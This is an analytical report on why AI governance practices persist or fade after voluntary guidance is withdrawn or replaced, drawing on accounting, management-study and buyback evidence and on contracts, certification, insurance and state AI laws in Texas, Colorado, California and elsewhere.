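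The two cases with high rates had both a deadline and an outside auditor, so the table can't separate the effect of one from the other. Companies without audited controls had the same COSO deadline as the rest, and most missed it. That suggests a deadline alone has little effect, although these companies were also smaller and had less money to spend on switching.

### What the AI replacements lacked

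Australia's replacement of its voluntary AI standard came with a table matching the old guidance to the new, though many of the table's references were wrong. Britain listed the differences between its old and new guidance for civil servants. Neither country had anything like the SEC's letters or the safety auditors' visits. An Australian retailer that still follows the ten guardrails does not have to tell anyone, and it has no certificate that will expire if it never reads the six practices that replaced them.

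Most such businesses resemble the American companies without audited controls more than the large audited ones. If they behave similarly, many will still be using the old standard several years after its replacement. They may well switch even more slowly, because even the smallest listed company had to name a framework in its annual report, and a business using AI has no such requirement. In Australia a slow switch would matter less, because the old and new guidance overlap so much.

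Frontier safety policies are closer to the accounting case, at least at Anthropic, which dates each version of its policy and has promised outside reviews. But a company that writes its own policy never has to decide whether to move to the new version, because the old one stops applying on the day the company replaces it. Reviewers can check whether the company's staff follow the current version.

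Certification bodies audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, and the same approach worked for workplace safety. When ISO revises the standard, these bodies will know which companies held the old certificate and which of them obtained the new one.

Adoption of the pending revision of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework will be harder to track. If researchers still ask only whether the framework influences a business, as in the survey Stanford HAI published, companies using version 1.0 and companies using its successor could give the same answer. The COSO researchers could tell users of the old and new versions apart only when companies named the version. Asking which version a company uses would add one line to the questionnaire.

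## Why do some practices outlast the guidance behind them?

Practices seem to last longest when someone inside the company is responsible for them, when they save or earn at least as much as they cost, or when a customer or a law makes it expensive to stop. The best evidence is on staff, and comes from Indian textile plants that had adopted new practices in an experiment. The arrival of a new manager accounted for more than half of the practices those plants later dropped. The evidence on contracts, insurance and law is weaker because it mostly shows what companies have reason to do rather than what they did.

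### A simple decision rule

As an illustration, suppose a company keeps a practice only while the practice is worth more than it costs:

**keep the practice if internal benefit + customers' demand + legal risk of dropping it > running cost**

Each term is an amount of money per year. Customers' demand is the profit the company would lose if buyers noticed that it had stopped the practice. Legal risk is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. The guidance has no separate term because it affects the decision only through these terms, for example when buyers ask whether a supplier follows it.

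The figures below are invented. They describe a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, keeps an AI register and continuously monitors its software after release.

| Yearly value | AI register | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Internal benefit | $5,000 | $70,000 |
| Customers' demand | $3,000 | $60,000 |
| Legal risk of dropping it | $2,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $10,000 | $160,000 |
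| Running cost | $6,000 | $150,000 |

The company keeps both practices. Then the government withdraws its guidance, and customers' demand for the practices falls by half because they no longer have a document to cite. The register is now worth $8,500 a year, still more than it costs. Monitoring is now worth only $130,000 a year, less than it costs, so the company stops it. The benefits of monitoring had only slightly exceeded its cost before the withdrawal. If it had prevented $200,000 of losses a year, the company would have kept it too, despite its cost.

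Real companies rarely have these figures. They may also drop a worthwhile practice because the person who understood it has left, or announce one they never intended to carry out.

### When the manager leaves

The best test of what happens after outside help ends is a study of Indian cotton-weaving firms. In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) returned to the firms nine years after a randomised experiment had changed how they ran their plants. The details below come from Bloom and colleagues' 2018 working paper.

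The experiment covered 28 plants at 17 family-owned firms near Mumbai. Consultants recorded which of 38 standard management practices each plant used, such as logging quality defects by type. They spent a month at selected plants in every firm, studying the problems and recommending changes. At firms randomly assigned to the treatment group, they stayed another four months to help managers carry out the recommendations.

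| Share of the 38 practices in use | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that received advice and four months of help | 25% | 60% | 46% | 40% |
| Plants that received advice only | 28% | 40% | 32% | 66% |

The unadjusted gap between the two groups narrowed from 20 percentage points to 14, but Bloom and colleagues' main estimate, which adjusts for where the plants started, stayed at about 20 points. The research team and the consultants wrote down their predictions before going back to the plants, and on average they expected steeper declines.

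The published abstract gives the loss as "about half" of the adopted practices, not 40%. Both figures can be right because the plants also added a few practices after 2011. The plants that received help dropped 16.7% of the 38 practices, nearly half of their original 35-point gain. They kept about 72% of the practices they were using in 2011.

Published AI guidance is more like the advice-only treatment, and probably weaker, since no consultant visits to explain it. The advice-only plants gained 12 points and kept four of them. This suggests that companies that adopt only the easy recommendations from a list may drop most of them within a few years, whether or not the list is withdrawn or replaced. But with so few plants, the difference between losing 40% and losing 66% could be due to chance.

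The researchers asked directors and plant managers why practices had ended. At the plants that had received help, the most common answer was a new plant manager, which accounted for 9.9 of the 16.7 points, or 59%. Other practices ended because directors were busy with finance or another family business, or because firms had decided that a practice wasn't worth the trouble.

Whether plants kept a practice also depended on the practice itself. No plant that adopted preventive maintenance, a system for disposing of old stock, or any of 12 other practices later gave it up. Plants were most likely to drop written procedures displayed on the wall and tasks that needed a manager's attention every day, such as meetings about defects. But they kept daily meetings with the production team, so needing daily attention was not enough to make plants drop a practice. Plants were also more likely to keep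 practices that were already common in the industry before 2008.

This mostly fits the decision rule. But every plant that received help lost some of its improvement, even though Bloom and colleagues had estimated that the original changes raised profits by about $325,000 per plant each year. Perhaps the plants dropped only the least useful practices, or perhaps new managers did not know what their predecessors had gained from them.

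Copying a practice across a company may make it less dependent on one person. At the firms that received help, directors introduced many of the new practices at plants the consultants had never worked with. Those plants were using 47% of the 38 practices in both 2011 and 2017. An AI register used by the legal, purchasing and security departments might similarly stay in use after any one manager leaves.

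AI practices could fade faster than weaving practices, though. A mill that prevents loom breakdowns gets the benefit itself. When an employer tests a hiring tool for bias, much of the benefit goes to job applicants, so a new manager looking for savings may see only the cost.

### When a whole team goes

AI companies have sometimes lost entire teams. Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which had about 30 members at its largest and about seven after a reorganisation the previous autumn. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, but lost the team that helped designers and engineers apply those rules to products. An outsider would not have noticed this change by comparing Microsoft's published principles before and after the layoffs.

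In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would look for ways to control AI much more capable than people. It dissolved the team ten months later. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share. If so, OpenAI was already failing to keep the promise while the people responsible for it were still there.

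Neither case shows which tests or reviews stopped. Some of the work may have moved to other teams along with the remaining staff. The interviews with AI ethics staff described earlier make the risk plausible, because those employees often relied on personal influence to get the work done.

### Programmes that existed mostly on paper

A company may also appear to keep a practice that it barely carried out in the first place. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, measured this gap between policy and practice by studying share buybacks at 412 large and medium-sized American companies. In a buyback, a company returns cash to investors by repurchasing its own shares. The board approves a number of shares but usually sets no date, so the company can announce a plan, benefit from the publicity and buy few shares or none.

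Buybacks suited the study because what a company promised and what it did could both be measured. Investors were pressing managers to show that they would not waste spare cash, and the companies adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. Westphal and Zajac found that, in a given year, a company bought on average only 9% of the shares it could still buy under its plan.

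They found that companies were less likely to carry out their plans if:

- the chief executive had more power over the board, for example by having been there longer than most directors;
- directors also sat on the boards of companies that had not carried out their own plans;
- the company had previously adopted a pay plan tying the chief executive's rewards to long-term results, and then not used it.

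The links between boards mattered more than the chief executive's power. In the study's main model, a company linked only to companies that had bought none of the shares they had announced they would buy would repurchase about 2 percentage points less a year than one linked only to companies that had bought them all. That is a large difference when the average is 9%. A typical difference in the chief executive's power changed the figure by about 0.4 points.

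Westphal and Zajac think directors learned from other boards that they could get the benefit of an announcement without following through. Their earlier research supports this. Companies had granted no shares under 54% of the long-term pay plans they adopted for chief executives, yet investors had welcomed those plans too.

Finance professor David Ikenberry and colleagues later found that companies only rarely announce buybacks they never plan to pursue, according to a University of Illinois account, *Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009). The two findings are compatible if many companies meant to buy shares and then bought them slowly. A low number in Westphal and Zajac's data does not prove that anyone set out to mislead investors.

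A practice may appear to outlast its guidance when it exists only on paper. A company can leave an announcement of an AI review board online at no cost, so a survey could count the board as a lasting practice even if it had met only once. Researchers could guard against this by asking for the dates of the board's last three meetings. They could also check whether the company kept earlier pledges, since past failures to follow through helped to predict new ones.

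### Customers, certificates and insurers

A contract can turn a voluntary practice into an obligation that remains after the government withdraws its guidance. Anthropic requires suppliers that store or process its data to have a documented security programme, undergo independent security audits and hold recognised certifications. It also expects its suppliers to apply equivalent standards to their own suppliers. A data-storage company that stopped its audits could lose Anthropic's business even if governments had withdrawn their security guidance.

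These terms concern security and don't show how often customers ask suppliers to test AI for bias or keep a register. But buyers could use the same kind of clause for such practices, and which version of the guidance applied would then depend on the wording. For example, if an Australian bank had signed a three-year contract in June 2025 requiring its software supplier to follow the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, the supplier might have to follow the standard's ten guardrails until June 2028, although the government replaced them four months after the signing. If the contract required it to follow the standard "as updated", the supplier would probably have to move to the six newer practices.

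Certificates work in a similar way. Anthropic, for example, is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published in December 2023, which covers matters such as how an organisation assesses risks and assigns responsibilities. An outside auditor usually visits a certified company every year, and the company has to renew its certificate every three years. If it lets a required practice lapse, the auditor can ask for a correction and may eventually withdraw the certificate. A company whose customers expect the certificate therefore has a reason to keep up the required practices, regardless of what NIST or any national government recommends.

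Current figures are little help in estimating how many companies are in this position. In Stanford HAI's survey, 36% of respondents named ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence, but they did not necessarily work for certified companies. Certification also has limits, because a company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers and can leave out some of the standard's suggested controls if it gives reasons. The auditor checks how the company manages AI, not whether a particular chatbot is safe.

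Insurers could push companies to maintain AI controls by asking about them before selling a policy, or by charging more if a company has none. They could also refuse to cover the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. An exclusion might make companies more careful, since they would have to pay for any damage themselves. But the insurer would then have no reason to check whether a company still kept a register or monitored its systems.

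### Texas and Colorado

A law can give companies a reason to follow a voluntary framework by offering them protection in court. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) does this. It has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Moore & Van Allen's *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws*. Under the act, a company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk.

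The Texas defence refers to the "most recent version" of the NIST profile, so a company that kept all its old practices and ignored a revision might no longer qualify through NIST, though it might through another framework, such as ISO/IEC 42001. The defence therefore encourages companies to follow the current guidance and gives them little reason to continue a practice that NIST has removed. The act has no provision for NIST withdrawing the profile altogether.

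Some practices can protect a company from liability even if it follows no framework. For example, a company can avoid liability if it finds a violation through testing, including red teaming, so it would still have a reason to keep testing if the NIST profile were withdrawn.

However, the legal risk is often small. The act prohibits a few uses of AI, such as deliberately encouraging suicide or intentionally discriminating against a protected group. Unequal results alone are not enough to prove that a company meant to discriminate, so the act gives an employer little reason to keep checking its hiring software against the four-fifths rule. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. After that, penalties range from $10,000 for a correctable violation to $200,000 for an uncorrectable one, and a continuing violation can bring up to $40,000 a day.

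Colorado has moved in the opposite direction. Besides providing the legal defence mentioned earlier, its 2024 AI act used the NIST framework to help judge whether a company's risk policy was reasonable, as National Law Review explained. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The old act never took effect, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), so companies that had adopted the NIST framework to qualify for the Colorado defence lost that reason to follow it before they could use the defence.

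The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), contains no reference to NIST or ISO and no defence for following a framework. It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, such as whether someone gets a job, a loan or a home. If the person is turned down, the company that used the tool must explain the tool's role within 30 days. On request, the company must also provide details such as the tool's name, version and developer. For at least three years, it must keep the records needed to prove its compliance.

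An AI register would make these duties much easier. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists no governance requirements under the new law but suggests that companies consider keeping an inventory of their AI. Colorado dropped the risk-management programmes and impact assessments that the 2024 act would have required. The company in the invented example would have a new legal reason to keep its register, but the repeal would have removed one of its reasons to pay for monitoring. It could still be liable under older discrimination laws if its software treated applicants unfairly.

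*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, predicts that businesses will still use AI governance frameworks to show that they took reasonable care. A survey of Colorado companies that had prepared for the 2024 act could test this prediction. It would be most useful before the new duties begin on 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by xAI could delay that date.

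Enforcement may also be light at first. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general's office plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw objects that this policy does not bind future enforcement and gives companies nothing concrete to plan around. For a company using the decision rule, the policy lowers the chance of a penalty in early 2027 by an unknown amount.

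Colorado's law also generally voids contract clauses that make a software developer or its customer pay for discrimination resulting from the other's conduct. Both can still buy insurance, but each has more reason to keep its own records and tests because it generally can't pass the cost of its own conduct to the other.

### Laws about a company's own framework

Other state laws require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In New York, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to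 Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Large developers in California still write their own frameworks, but under SB 53 a developer that fails to follow its published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It can change the framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and give its reasons. A developer that wanted to test every six months instead of every three, as Anthropic did in 2024, would have to revise its framework before testing less often or risk a penalty.

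A law can keep a practice going after a company has dropped it from its voluntary policy. In February 2026 Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The separate framework it had published two months earlier to meet legal requirements covers both. That framework also covers cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation, for which the voluntary policy has no thresholds. Someone who read only the voluntary policy might conclude that Anthropic no longer assessed nuclear risks, although the legal framework describes such assessments.

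These laws deal mainly with severe risks from the most capable models, so they don't cover ordinary businesses or most AI practices. For example, they don't require a shop that stops checking its recruitment software for bias, or the small company that made the software, to publish a framework.

### Liability for a broken promise

General consumer law can apply even where no AI law does. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but had kept them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the facial-recognition models it had built with users' photos.

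The same reasoning could apply to a company that announced bias testing because of government guidance. If it stops testing but its website still says "we test every hiring tool before release", the claim can mislead customers whether or not the guidance still exists. A specific claim like this is much easier to challenge than "we are committed to responsible AI", which hardly any conduct could contradict.

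But a company can also avoid future liability by deleting the claim, which costs less than continuing the tests. A cautious lawyer might recommend deleting the claim even if the tests are going well, in case a team misses a test.

### Does legal risk make companies promise less?

Some critics argue that enforceable commitments lead companies to promise less. If a developer promises monthly tests and sees a 10% chance each year of missing one and paying a $1 million penalty, the promise has an expected cost of $100,000 a year. By promising "regular" tests instead, the developer can avoid nearly all of that cost and still test every month. But the public loses a promise it could check, and a new manager who wants to save money can later cut back on tests without breaking the vaguer promise.

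The best evidence for the argument that legal exposure makes companies promise less comes from the companies that withdrew from parts of the EU's disinformation code before it came under legal oversight. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its voluntary policy is weaker evidence. It came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the company mainly attributed it to competitors' behaviour and to safeguards it could not yet achieve. Anthropic's legal framework also covers several risks that its voluntary policy leaves out, which is hard to explain if legal exposure always has this effect.

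The argument is also stronger for some laws than for others. Companies could leave parts of the EU code, but a large developer in California must publish a framework. It can still write the framework in cautious and general terms. The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, so a company that wants a reputation for safety may accept the risk of a fine.

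Texas largely avoids the problem because its defence depends on what a company does. A company that follows the NIST profile can use the defence without having announced anything, so it has a reason to keep the practice and no reason to weaken a public promise. This makes the practice harder for researchers to study, because a company may never have to show it to anyone unless the attorney general investigates.
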